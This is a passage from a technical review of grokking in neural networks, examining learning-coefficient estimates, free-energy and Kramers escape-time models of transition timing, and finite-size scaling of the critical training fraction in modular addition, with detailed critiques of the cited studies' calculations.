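But those neurons are far from independent. A neuron with frequency k has incoming weights built from only four waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the two numbers. Four waves have ten distinct pairwise products, so the neurons that share a frequency contribute at most ten independent tables of coefficients. For p = 53, the 26 frequencies allow at most 260 independent neurons, so a network of 1,024 such neurons breaks the independence condition. Cullen and colleagues suggest using an effective width in that case too. With K_eff = 260, the late value falls to 20,540, below the early one. A network with only five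 frequencies, like the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, would have at most 50 independent neurons and a late value of 3,950.

This estimate is rough because dependent neurons can still add to λ when a direction that is flat to first order raises the loss at higher order. It suggests that the rotation algorithm is simpler than the formula with K = 1,024 implies, and that silent neurons have little to do with the difference. It also predicts that λ levels off as the network gets wider, which the experiments did not find.

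### The early formula describes a different model

Even if no neurons become inactive and all are independent, the comparison is unfair because the two formulas describe models with different numbers of adjustable weights, 54,272 for the early model and 162,816 for the late one. The free energy formula compares regions of a single parameter space, so the memorising solution needs a λ calculated with its first layer also free to vary.

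The late formula has no term specific to addition. It applies to any solution that meets its conditions, including a memorising one, and would give that solution the same λ of 80,896 if all its neurons were active. Under this formula, the memorising and generalising solutions can therefore differ in λ only if they use different numbers of neurons.

The training questions give a better comparison, since λ on the training loss is well defined for both solutions. With all weights free, λ for the memorising solution is at least 27,136, the value for its output layer alone, because letting the first layer move can only add directions. It is at most about 29,786, the limit set by the number of training outputs. The same limit applies to the generalising solution, so that solution can be at most 10% more complex than the memorising one and could be much simpler.

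Cullen and colleagues also give a formula for the early λ that lets all weights move. It applies in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights stay so close to their starting values that the outputs change almost linearly with them. There λ is half the rank of a matrix that measures how the outputs respond to each weight. For this network, λ could be as high as 74,438 on the full table, nearly three times the frozen-layer value, so the early λ depends heavily on the choice of approximation.

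The frozen-layer proof also averages over all p² questions and assumes that the network fits every one exactly, which leaves it nothing to grok. An exact fit with random neurons takes about 2,809 of them. At that width the early λ is 53 × 2,809 / 2, or 74,438, which is the maximum for any solution on this task. So where the assumption holds, the generalising solution cannot be more complex than the early one, whatever the late formula gives.

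The formulas neither establish nor refute that grokking lowers λ. The case that it does comes from the 2023 counts, the arithmetic about dependent neurons, and the measurements.

### What the experiments measured

Cullen and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 epochs, usually with p = 53 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵, and ran Lau and colleagues' estimator on checkpoints saved every 100 epochs. In the trained networks, the estimated λ rose linearly with p at fixed width and linearly with width at fixed p. They present both results as validation of the scaling in their formula.

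The lines are weak evidence for the late formula, because the number of weights in the network, 3pK, and the upper bound of the early formula are also linear in p and in K. The slope could distinguish these possibilities, since the late formula predicts that each extra neuron adds 79 to the complexity at p = 53, but the estimator cannot measure slopes on an absolute scale. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler settings on one trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude, with a log-linear dependence on the strength of the spring. They conclude that comparing theoretical and estimated values is complicated, and that comparisons between estimates require fixed sampler settings.

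Their settings explain why the absolute values cannot match. They replaced the usual n/log n, about 160 for 1,124 samples, with a factor of 30. At that noise level, the loss of a solution with λ = 27,136 should rise by 27,136 / 30, or about 900 per sample, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a squared-error loss of only about one half. No sampler can explore the neighbourhood of a solution under those conditions, because the quadratic approximation breaks down long before the loss has risen that far. The estimates must measure how the loss responds to larger disturbances than the theory covers.

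The dependence on width also conflicts with the 2023 estimates, which rose only slightly with network size, as one would expect if extra neurons mostly add flat directions. Cullen and colleagues conclude the opposite from their own plot, arguing that if a wide network were just a narrow one with spare neurons, λ would be the same at every width. Gromov's solution partly supports both views. The wider network computes a more accurate answer, with all the neurons helping to cancel the unwanted waves, but the number of independent features stops growing at 260 for p = 53.

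The data also limit the complexity. The estimator uses only the training questions, which have 59,572 output values, so the ceiling is half that number, 29,786. The late formula reaches it at K = 377. If the linear trend continues past that width, the directions the formula counts cannot be causing it. The sampler may be the cause, because it adds noise to every weight, and its estimate may reflect the number of weights in a wide network before the sampler has properly explored the flat directions. Running the 2023 and 2026 networks with the same sampler settings would be a simple test.

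The curves over training are more informative than the final values. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated λ followed the test loss closely and fell as the network began to generalise. The pattern also appeared when they changed the modulus, width, learning rate and weight decay. In a multi-layer transformer that learned the same task without a delay, λ again followed the test error, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke. But as with the 2023 plots, the curve might follow the test loss simply because it reflects the size of the weights.

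Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, during training. The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions and a common measure of how sharp a minimum is. They estimated it by multiplying the Hessian by 100 random vectors and averaging the results, which avoids computing the whole matrix. They interpreted a falling trace as a sign that training is moving into a broader basin, the change that λ is meant to capture.

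The two quantities are still not interchangeable, because curvature depends on the scale of the loss and λ does not. Positive and negative curvature can also cancel in the trace. For example, x² − y² has a trace of zero although it curves along both axes.

### Other signs of simplification

*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a far larger network and supports the idea that networks become simpler as they grok, although it does not estimate λ for that network. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a 48-layer transformer on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97, using half of each table as training data, and examined it after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps.

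Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input. They copied a head's output from one question into the processing of another and recorded how far the answer shifted. After 1,000 steps, when the network had memorised the training data, influential heads were scattered over all the layers. After 100,000 steps, they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16 layers. Skipping the heads in any of the middle layers then had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas skipping early or late ones ruined it.

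They also looked for the rotation algorithm in the embedding, the table that turns each number into a list of values. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the embedding's energy became concentrated in a few frequencies, and the 97 numbers formed a ring. The concentration also rose sharply without weight decay, though strong decay made it greater.

To measure compressibility, Zhang and colleagues rounded every weight to one of four levels, cut the weight matrices into 4-by-4 blocks, and scored each block by how rarely tiny random computer programs produce its pattern, so irregular patterns score higher. The total score stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply as it began to generalise. Two standard measures of a matrix's effective rank fell at the same time. The total score stayed high when they trained on random labels, and it jumped back up when they shuffled the weights of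 a trained network. Since shuffling keeps the same set of values, shrinking weights alone cannot explain the drop.

The study's layer-by-layer results are inconsistent. The appendix reports that the middle layers simplify the most and that the layers that simplify most matter most to the answer, yet the network can skip the middle layers. One of these results also seems to come from a 12-layer model, which the listed settings don't mention, so the layer-by-layer claims are less secure than the overall drop in the score.

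The study calculates λ for a separate, much simpler model that Zhang and colleagues designed as a stand-in for the transformer. The model has p² weights, one for each pair of frequencies, and they take λ to be half the number of nonzero weights. λ is 4,704.5 when the model memorises, which uses all the weights, and 48.5 when it adds by rotation, which needs only the 97 weights for pairs with matching frequencies. The training objective penalises the number of nonzero weights, and a threshold deletes weak ones at every step, so the sudden fall in λ follows from the design, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the model as a way to generate hypotheses and do not claim to have derived it from gradient training.

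### Why λ falls here and rose in the autoencoder

The estimated λ went up at each transition in the polygon runs of Chen and colleagues, but in modular addition it goes down when the network starts to generalise. The free energy formula is consistent with both because the loss behaves differently in the two systems.

While the autoencoder is on a plateau, its loss can still fall. Solutions with lower loss store more features, which constrains more weights, so λ rises as the loss falls. Similarly, a modular addition network's estimated λ climbs towards its peak as the network memorises more training answers. By the time the network begins to generalise, its training loss is already close to zero, so the free energy can fall further only if λ falls. The autoencoder cannot lower λ while keeping the same loss, because the 18 families of solutions in its catalogue all have different losses.

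This makes trouble for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which the generalising solution should overtake the memorising one in the posterior at some sample size. With ΔL near zero, the switch equation reduces to

log n = Δc / |Δλ|,

where Δλ is negative and Δc is positive if the constant terms favour memorising. Without constants there is no crossing at all, because the generalising solution has the lower free energy for every n above 1.

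The 2023 learning coefficients for p = 53, with 80% of the table as training data, were about 1,124 for the memorising solution and 212 for the generalising one. With these figures, the crossing would fall at 1,000 samples only if the constants favoured memorising by about 6,300. In the autoencoder, the published difference between the pentagon's and hexagon's constants was 2.75. A much larger gap makes some sense for modular addition, because every direction in which the loss rises contributes to the constant and the solutions differ by nearly two thousand such directions. But nobody has calculated these constants.

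A crossing could also arise because the memorising solution changes with n. The switch equation assumes that each solution's λ stays fixed as n grows, which is true of a hexagon. A network that stores its answers separately has more to store with every new example, so its λ grows with n. It may be simpler than the generalising solution on a small enough dataset, but it will lose that advantage as the dataset grows. This could reasonably be called a Bayesian transition, though a different equation would govern it.

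So grokking is a counterexample to the simplest form of the hypothesis, which ignores constants and holds λ fixed. Grokking better fits the looser claim that training tends to end in a region of lower free energy for its dataset. The autoencoder is harder to reconcile with that claim, because its training runs never reached the hexagon even though the posterior favoured it.

### What the formulas leave out about timing

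Cullen and colleagues also tried to connect λ with the length of the delay. They define a severity score as the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run. A network that memorises at once and generalises halfway through training scores about 0.5. Both the score and the highest λ reached during training fall as the learning rate rises. They suggest that larger steps steer training away from sharp, complex solutions, so there is less to undo before the network generalises.

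The explanation is reasonable, but a higher learning rate also speeds up every process in training, including the growth of the rotation mechanism, and that alone would lower the score. Runs that end with test accuracy below 95% also score zero, the same as runs with no delay. This could hide the most severe cases at low learning rates, where some runs may not finish grokking in time.

Cullen and colleagues call the link between learning rate and λ "an interpretive connection rather than a direct derivation". Neither of their formulas contains a learning rate or a number of training steps. Their analysis is about which solution the posterior prefers when there is a lot of data, and they leave open how that preference relates to the path that gradient training takes.

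Zhang and colleagues also compared a predicted sample size with observed training time. Across nine primes p from 29 to 113, the time to grok grew roughly as p^2.2, so it was about 20 times longer at p = 113 than at p = 29. They calculated a critical sample size n* from their simplified machine and found that it rose in proportion to the measured times. To connect the two, they let n stand for the number of examples processed so far, a step they call heuristic. But the transformer trains on a fixed dataset, so the actual sample size does not grow during training.

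Their equation also predicts the transition in the wrong direction. It gives the memorising machine a perfect fit and a complexity penalty of βp² log n, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The generalising machine has a penalty of βp log n plus a small error ε for each sample. This error term grows in proportion to n, faster than log n, so beyond n* the memorising machine has the lower sum. Zhang and colleagues write the reverse, that the error term dominates for small n and the logarithm for large n. The deletion threshold is proportional to the square root of (log n)/n. With β = 1 it falls from 0.30 at n = 100 to 0.06 at n = 4,704, although they describe it as rising with more data.

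The match with training time therefore depends on n* growing at about the right rate. The equation sets n*/log n proportional to p² − p, so n* grows slightly faster than p², and the measured times grow at a similar rate. Any quantity that grows slightly faster than the size of the addition table would also have matched.

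## Can a free-energy difference predict how long a transition takes?

The free-energy formula has no term for training time. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to add one by borrowing from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy (the Arrhenius law of 1889). The hypothesis is that a network's waiting time between two solutions depends exponentially on how far the free energy falls from one to the other:

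log r = β_eff ΔF + constant.

Here r is the number of training steps between checkpoint i, where the network has memorised, and checkpoint j, where it generalises. ΔF is the change in free energy, and β_eff is a positive factor that stands for the learning rate, the batch size and similar settings.

To test this, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using a random 40% of the 2,809 questions as training data. For each of the 168 networks that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after grokking, computed ΔF and plotted log r against it. The fitted line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada judged consistent with the hypothesis, but its R² was low, so ΔF accounted for little of the variation in waiting times.

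It is hard to tell which slope the hypothesis predicts. Lakkapragada defines ΔF as F_i − F_j, the free energy before minus the free energy after, and states that it is negative, but this difference is positive if grokking lowers the free energy. With β_eff positive, the formula gives a rising line whether ΔF is positive or negative, but the fitted line falls. In words, the hypothesis is that bigger drops in free energy take exponentially longer. A falling line agrees with this if the horizontal axis shows F_j − F_i, because the biggest drops are then furthest to the left. If the axis shows F_i − F_j, the falling line means that bigger drops took less time.

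The waiting time may also affect ΔF. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its training loss by making the right answers more certain. With 1,124 samples, each 0.01 drop in training loss lowers the free energy by about 11 units. The longer the wait between i and j, the further the loss can fall, so a long delay could produce a large drop in free energy.

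### The runs that never grokked

The fit uses only the 168 of 500 runs that grokked during training. This leaves out the longest waits, because a run that would have grokked after the last training step looks the same as one that never would. The bias can be estimated by assuming that each run has the same small chance of grokking at every step, as it would if it were waiting for a random push over a barrier. If a third of the runs grok during training, the true average wait is 2.4 run lengths, but the average among the runs that grokked is 0.47. If the transition becomes four times slower, the true average rises to ten run lengths and the observed one to 0.49. Even a strong dependence of waiting time on ΔF would therefore leave almost no slope among the 168 runs, so the low R² is weak evidence for or against such a dependence.

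*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) shows the same bias in runs with a known cutoff. Of 25 one-layer transformers with standard settings, 8 passed 95% test accuracy on modular addition within 50,000 epochs, taking 37,350 epochs on average. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952, which is still too low because those runs had not yet passed 95%. The measured time also depends on whether a run must stay above 95% or only pass it once. All 25 of the standard two-layer networks passed 95%, but 22 later fell back to 95% or below at some checkpoint.

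### The superposition runs

Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 superposition autoencoders, each trained for 4,500 steps. One run can contain several transitions. To find them, Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve over about ten steps and counted any segment that contributed at least 10% of the run's total fall in loss. The fitted line sloped upwards with this rule but downwards with a cruder one that skipped the smoothing. The transition times also fell into three clusters. Lakkapragada thought these might come from the detection rule or from such small models changing at nearly fixed steps, and called the experiment inconclusive.

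The 10% rule can miss real transitions. In the six-feature model of Chen and colleagues, when a run's loss falls from 0.264 to 0.062 at the 5⁺-gon, the rule counts a transition only if the loss drops by at least 0.020 in one segment. The last move, from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, lowers the loss by only 0.007, so the rule misses it.

### The height of the pass

Better data would not repair the hypothesis, because it uses the wrong energy. In reaction-rate theory, the time to leave a state depends on the height of the barrier around it. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, due to Kramers, for the rate k at which a noisy particle escapes from a valley:

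k = (ω₀ω_b / 2π) exp(−ΔE/T).

ΔE is the height of the pass above the valley floor, T is the strength of the noise, and ω₀ and ω_b measure the curvature at the floor and at the pass. The average wait is 1/k.

The loss (x² − 1)² has two equally deep valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hill of height 1 between them. The free-energy difference between the valleys is zero, but the time a particle takes to cross the hill depends strongly on the noise level T. It is about 165 time units at T = 0.2 and about 24,500 at T = 0.1. Lowering the right-hand valley by 1, with the hill and the left-hand valley unchanged, does not affect the time to cross from left to right, but it makes the return trip take roughly 150 times longer at T = 0.2. The difference between the valleys therefore determines where the particle spends most of its time in the long run, but not when it first crosses.

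The free-energy difference could still correlate with how long a transition takes. Chemists find that within a family of similar reactions, those that release more energy tend to have lower barriers. If neural networks behaved the same way, bigger drops in free energy would go with shorter waits, the reverse of what Lakkapragada proposed. Nobody has measured the barriers that would settle this, and Lakkapragada lists finding a way to estimate them as an open problem. A free-energy barrier could be a ridge of high loss or a very narrow passage at low loss, since either would slow the network down.

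Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the barrier version directly. They used three-layer linear networks with 170 weights and a penalty on the squared weights, on a task with two features to learn. They trained a network with a penalty strong enough to make it drop the weaker feature, then reduced the penalty and continued training. The network kept the one-feature solution for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second feature. A network that started from random weights learned both features in about ten epochs.

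They then varied the learning rate over a tenfold range with the batch size fixed, and averaged the escape time over 50 runs at each of five settings. The noise in SGD grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size, so under Kramers' formula the logarithm of the escape time should be linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate. The linear fit had an R² of 0.991.

The height of the barrier is less convincing. The fitted slope implies a height of 0.15, but the height calculated from the loss is 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the gap to the curvature of the loss in the network's many other directions. But in the formula they cite, those curvatures multiply the waiting time by a factor that does not depend on the noise, so they move the line up or down without changing its slope. The calculated height is also doubtful. At the stated penalty of 0.32, their equations put the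 barrier for the weaker feature at 0.028 rather than 0.003. The equations also give a higher penalised loss with that feature (0.340) than without it (0.320), so the state the network escaped to should have been the less favourable one. The paper gives the penalty for the same plot as 0.32 in one place and 0.03 in another, which may explain the mismatch.

Noise cannot fully explain grokking. Cullen and colleagues describe SGD as a sampler whose temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by nB, where B is the batch size, and note that full-batch training corresponds to zero temperature. At zero temperature, the sampler cannot cross a barrier. Yet Hampton and colleagues trained on full batches, and many of their networks grokked. Something other than noise, such as the slow effect of weight decay, must have ended the delay in those runs.

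### Checks of the estimator on known models

The waiting-time test also depends on estimates of the learning coefficient λ. With 1,124 samples, an error of 10 in λ shifts the free energy by about 70 units. Lakkapragada checked the estimator on models whose λ is easier to work out.

The best check used a linear network that maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs through a bottleneck of r units, f(x) = W₂W₁x. The network has 200r weights, but many settings give the same function, because any invertible r-by-r matrix can be inserted between W₁ and W₂ and undone again. The matrices of rank r form a smooth surface with r(2d − r) dimensions, where d = 100, so

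λ = r(2d − r)/2 = 100r − 0.5r².

The estimates followed 87.3r − 0.43r², which is 11% to 13% below the true value at every rank. At full rank, the network has 20,000 weights, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 10,000. The true λ is 5,000, and the fit gives about 4,440. The estimator therefore captured most of the redundancy, at least where the loss is smooth and λ can be found by a simple dimension count.

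The second check used polynomials. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and the model is regular, so λ should be (d + 1)/2, which Lakkapragada rounds to d/2. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 samples, with the inputs confined to [−1, 1], [−0.75, 0.75] or [−0.5, 0.5]. The estimates were below d/2, and they were lower for narrower intervals. Lakkapragada attributes this to the model becoming singular when the inputs are restricted, because two different polynomials may agree on the whole interval.

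Two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients, because their difference is also a polynomial, and a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. The exact λ is therefore (d + 1)/2 on every interval.

One of two likelier causes is that the loss barely responds to the high powers. On [−0.5, 0.5], x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so changing its coefficient by 1 has almost no effect on the loss, although the direction is not exactly flat. Because of the estimator's spring, this lowers the estimate. At Lakkapragada's spring strength of 1 and the usual noise level for 500 samples, a direction contributes its full ½ only if a unit change in the coefficient raises the loss by much more than 0.006. On this interval, the narrowest, such a change raises the loss by 0.0125 for x² and by only 0.002 for x³. If each power is treated separately, those from x³ upwards mostly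 drop out of the estimate. On a wider interval more of them contribute, which matches the order Lakkapragada found.

The other cause is the number of samples, which limits the estimate as it does in modular addition. The 500 data points can constrain at most 500 directions, so the estimate cannot exceed 250, whereas the value for a polynomial of degree 1,000 should be about 500.

A third experiment used autoencoders with nonlinear layers and data of increasing rank r, and the estimates of λ rose almost linearly with r (R² = 0.998). Nobody has calculated the exact λ for these networks, so this result cannot confirm that the estimator is accurate. The bottleneck also had r units, each with 256 weights attached, so an estimate that only tracked the number of weights would have risen linearly too. In another experiment, on fitting sine waves, a wide network that memorised had a lower estimated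 λ than a linear model built from sines and cosines that generalised. SLT's explanation of grokking requires the generalising solution to have the lower λ within a single network, but a comparison between two architectures can give the opposite ranking.

### From gradient training to the posterior

Even an exact λ describes a Bayesian learner, not necessarily a network trained by SGD. *Math for AI safety* cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. Their derivation makes a link between Bayesian learning and SGD training plausible, but it does not give the distribution of solutions that training reaches or how long it takes to reach them.

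Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous medium, such as water seeping through soil. The pores are the regions of low loss. Under ordinary diffusion the distance from the starting point grows like the square root of time, but late in training the weights of real networks move more slowly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker explain the slowdown with two numbers. The learning coefficient λ describes how much low-loss volume there is, and the spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly the moving weights fill it. Together they give

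distance ~ t^(d_s/2λ),

so if d_s equals λ the weights diffuse normally, and if d_s is half of λ the distance grows only like the fourth root of time.

Within a region where λ is constant, the model predicts that SGD settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the loss and D measures how fast the weights diffuse there. Raising this distribution to the power mD gives the data part of the posterior for m samples, exp(−mL), up to a constant factor. In this sense, SGD samples a tempered posterior. It can also give less probability than the posterior does to places it cannot easily reach.

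Hennick and De Baerdemacker set

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale over which they average the landscape. They note that this makes diffusion faster where λ is small, but that is true only if ξ is greater than 1. Their best fit was ξ = 0.5, and there the formula makes diffusion faster where λ is large.

The power law from the slow-diffusion model fitted the distances measured in three small language models and three image classifiers, with an r² of at least 0.98. The results also satisfied a predicted inequality, d_s ≤ λ. But d_s was calculated from the fitted exponent, d_s/2λ, so the inequality just means that the distance grew no faster than the square root of time. The exponents for the image classifiers were 0.004 or lower. At an exponent of 0.004, the distance grows by about 3% over 2,000 steps, so for these models the excellent fit shows little more than that the weights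 had nearly stopped moving.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the posterior itself with 500 small networks, all trained on the same 512 points from two interleaved half-moons. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share with its share in an approximate Bayesian posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After tempering, the two sets of shares agreed closely, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the mismatch between distributions) of 0.009. But they chose ξ to make the distributions agree, and they started the Bayesian sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and λ. Both distributions would therefore probably miss any region that SGD never reaches, and the theory's main claim is about such regions.

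The theory also predicts that the average time to leave a region is proportional to ε^λ/(DC), where ε is the excess loss that confines the weights and C measures how easy the exits are to find. With ε = 0.01, each extra unit of λ shortens the stay a hundredfold, so the network stays longest in simple solutions. The time depends on the complexity of the starting region and how easy its exits are to find, but not on the free energy of the destination, so the same objection to Lakkapragada's hypothesis applies. The proof assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the loss is flat inside the region, and nobody has measured C for a network that groks.

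Hennick and De Baerdemacker do not claim to cover grokking. Their steady state requires λ to be locally constant, which they expect away from transitions. When they trained with small batches in conditions that produce grokking, the weights and the estimated λ made sudden large jumps. They say their equation would need an extra term to account for these jumps.

Grokking may not involve a barrier. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses noisy training after the loss has reached its minimum, when the weights can drift along a connected set of equally good settings. The noise pulls the weights towards more singular regions, and the pull grows without limit as they approach. If a path of nearly zero training loss connects the memorising solution to the generalising one, the delay is the time it takes to drift along it.

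### A predicted switch in networks that learn to copy

The strongest comparison between a calculated posterior and trained networks comes from a different toy task. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a network with a single attention head that must output, at each position, the symbol one place earlier. This copying operation is the first half of an induction head. Their sequences had 25 positions and 5 possible symbols.

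Lavie and colleagues did not use λ in this calculation. They averaged over all the weights of a very wide network to obtain a posterior over the attention pattern alone, and reduced the pattern to a mixture of attending equally to every position and attending only to the previous one. The prior favours equal attention, while the data favour attending to the previous position more strongly with every training sequence. For standard softmax attention, the negative log posterior has two minima, which become equally deep at about 300 sequences. The predicted critical sample size grows roughly like L ln² L with the sequence length L.

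Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, with Adam (a common variant of SGD) and then with SGD with added noise. The strength of copying jumped and the loss fell abruptly near the predicted threshold of 300 sequences. The predicted threshold also tracked the measured one when they varied the sequence length and the number of symbols. For a simplified linear form of attention, the theory correctly predicted a gradual change.

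This is a good match for a prediction made without fitting λ to trained networks, but two features of the method make it a weaker test of the posterior than it looks. The noisy runs started from the weights that Adam had found, so their agreement with Adam is partly built in. For linear attention, Lavie and colleagues also removed Adam runs that got stuck in a worse minimum. They point out that training for infinite time and then removing the noise need not give the same result as removing the noise first, because noiseless training can get stuck. No softmax run got stuck, which is a little surprising, since when two minima compete, the old one normally remains for a while after the transition.

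### When training time really is sample size

Each of those runs used a fixed dataset, so the theory predicted how much data a switch needs, not how many training steps. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did predict a transition time from a difference between two solutions. They trained transformers on data from a fixed set of tasks, generating new sequences at every step. In one version, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network is given a series of draws and predicts the next. It can memorise the urns from training or estimate the mix from the draws alone, which also works for new urns. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, and its complexity grows with the number of urns.

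Wurgaft and colleagues wrote the log posterior odds of memorising over generalising as

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the advantage in loss and ΔK is the extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data of each strategy. Setting the expression to zero gives the step at which memorising should take over. They fitted three numbers (α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK) to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs. The calculated odds then correlated at 0.98 or better with how closely the networks' outputs resembled memorising. The predicted time of the switch also rose faster than in proportion to the number of urns, as the measured time did, although the last two measured points departed from the prediction.

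The free-energy difference between two solutions can predict when the transition happens here because every training step uses new data, so N measures both evidence and training. The network doesn't seem to stay in the old strategy for long after the odds begin to favor the new one. The predicted number of steps depends on the fitted values of α and γ, so the theory could not have predicted it before any network had been trained. In modular addition, the evidence stops growing after the first epoch because later epochs repeat the same data.

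## Where grokking begins as the modulus grows

A network that trains on too small a fraction of the modular addition table memorises those examples and never learns to add. The fraction at which this changes is called the critical training fraction, and Gromov thought someone would eventually be able to calculate it. The critical fraction matters for SLT because the number of training examples is n = fp², so raising either the fraction f or the modulus p gives the network more evidence. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the critical fraction over a wide range of p and asked whether the change there is a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

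### Why one sharp curve proves little

For a single modulus, test accuracy usually rises steeply with f. But many ordinary processes give steep curves, and a curve from a finite system is always smooth when viewed closely enough. Physicists therefore measure the same curve in systems of increasing size and check whether it keeps getting steeper, a method called finite-size scaling.

Suppose, for example, that each voter tosses a coin that lands heads with probability f. At f = 0.6, heads wins a majority 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. At f = 0.5, heads wins half the time for any odd number of voters. If we plot the probability of a heads majority against f, the curves for different numbers of voters therefore all cross at 0.5, and they steepen towards a step as the number of voters grows. The average share of heads is f for any number of voters, so its curve never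 steepens.

The method needs a size variable that makes the system larger without changing what kind of system it is. It also needs an order parameter, a quantity that is small on one side of the transition and large on the other, like the magnetisation of iron. If there is a transition, suitably scaled curves for different sizes cross at the same point, and the fluctuations near that point keep growing with size, whereas in a smooth crossover they level off.

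### From 13 primes to 397

Bi and colleagues used the modulus p as the size, arguing that a larger prime gives a larger version of the same task, whereas widening a network changes the model. By contrast, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) applies finite-size scaling to networks of different widths.

Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal representation is. They fed held-out questions to a trained transformer, recorded the 128 numbers it computes just before its answer, and measured how much these vary along each of 128 perpendicular directions. The order parameter is the logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the top five directions and the variance in the rest. If the top five hold 90% of the variance, it equals log 9, or 2.2. A network that adds by rotation needs only a few cosines and sines, so most of its variance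 should lie in a few directions. A cutoff of three directions led to the same conclusion as five, and a cutoff of ten separated the two states less well.

The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs for addition. Each run trained the same two-layer transformer for up to 40,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0. A second sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. All 50 seeds of a combination shared the same training questions, so the differences between them came from the starting weights and training noise.

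To look for crossings, Bi and colleagues computed a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets are averages over seeds. Multiplying every m by the same factor leaves U unchanged, so one can compare U between primes. If all seeds give the same m, U is 2/3, and it falls as they spread out.

The curves of m against f became steeper as p grew. The cumulant curves crossed near f = 0.39 in the first sweep and near 0.418 in the second. The crossing did not drift significantly as p increased in either sweep. The scatter of the crossings shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

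The narrower scatter is less impressive than it looks, because the second sweep covered only a window of width 0.10, where crossings placed at random would have a standard deviation of 0.029. Bi and colleagues also kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch, which makes the remaining ones look less scattered. An earlier analysis of the same kind put the first sweep's boundary at 0.411, so the choice of crossings alone moves it by about 0.02. The boundaries for subtraction and multiplication were 0.465 and 0.431.

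### Transition or crossover

Bi and colleagues then took the largest variance of m between seeds for each prime and fitted it with both a power of p, which grows without limit, and a curve that levels off. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score based on closeness of fit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Both curves had two parameters, so the penalty was the same. The power law had the lower (better) AIC, by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. By the usual reading, the levelling curve is about 300 times less plausible than the power law in the first sweep and 4,400 times less plausible in the second.

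These odds apply only to the levelling curve that Bi and colleagues chose, A(1 − e^(−bp)), which never grows faster than in proportion to p. If the variance rose faster than that up to p = 397 and levelled off at p = 5,000, the comparison would still favour the power law. They acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative.

They also say their claim would have been refuted if the curves had not steepened with p, if the crossings had drifted steadily, if the levelling curve had fitted better, or if the shared crossing had disappeared in the second sweep. None of these happened. Stating these conditions in advance is a merit, since few papers that call grokking a phase transition do so, but the second sweep was too narrow to reveal a boundary far from 0.4.

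They could not determine the order of the transition. In a first-order transition, such as melting ice, the order parameter jumps and both states can exist at the boundary, while in a continuous transition it changes without a jump. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue for a first-order transition in very wide networks. Žunković and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, exactly solved simpler models in which a classifier separates two groups of points, and found a continuous transition. In their one-dimensional model the test error falls to zero in a straight line, but they expect this shape to depend on the data distribution.

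SLT suggests that the transition is first-order, because it describes transitions as competition between two separate regions of parameters. Near the boundary, some seeds should then memorise and others generalise, forming two distinct clusters of m. The evidence is mixed. The lowest value of U, extrapolated to infinite p, was 0.00 ± 0.16 in the first sweep and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second, and a clearly negative minimum is typical of first-order transitions. If one seed in five had a large m and the rest had m near zero, U would be exactly −0.67. But a long-tailed distribution with a single peak can also make U negative, and an exponential distribution of m gives U = −1. The distributions that Bi and colleagues examined at p = 307 and p = 397 had one peak, though one of their two tests for clusters required groups of similar size and would have missed a small cluster.

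### What the learning coefficient predicts

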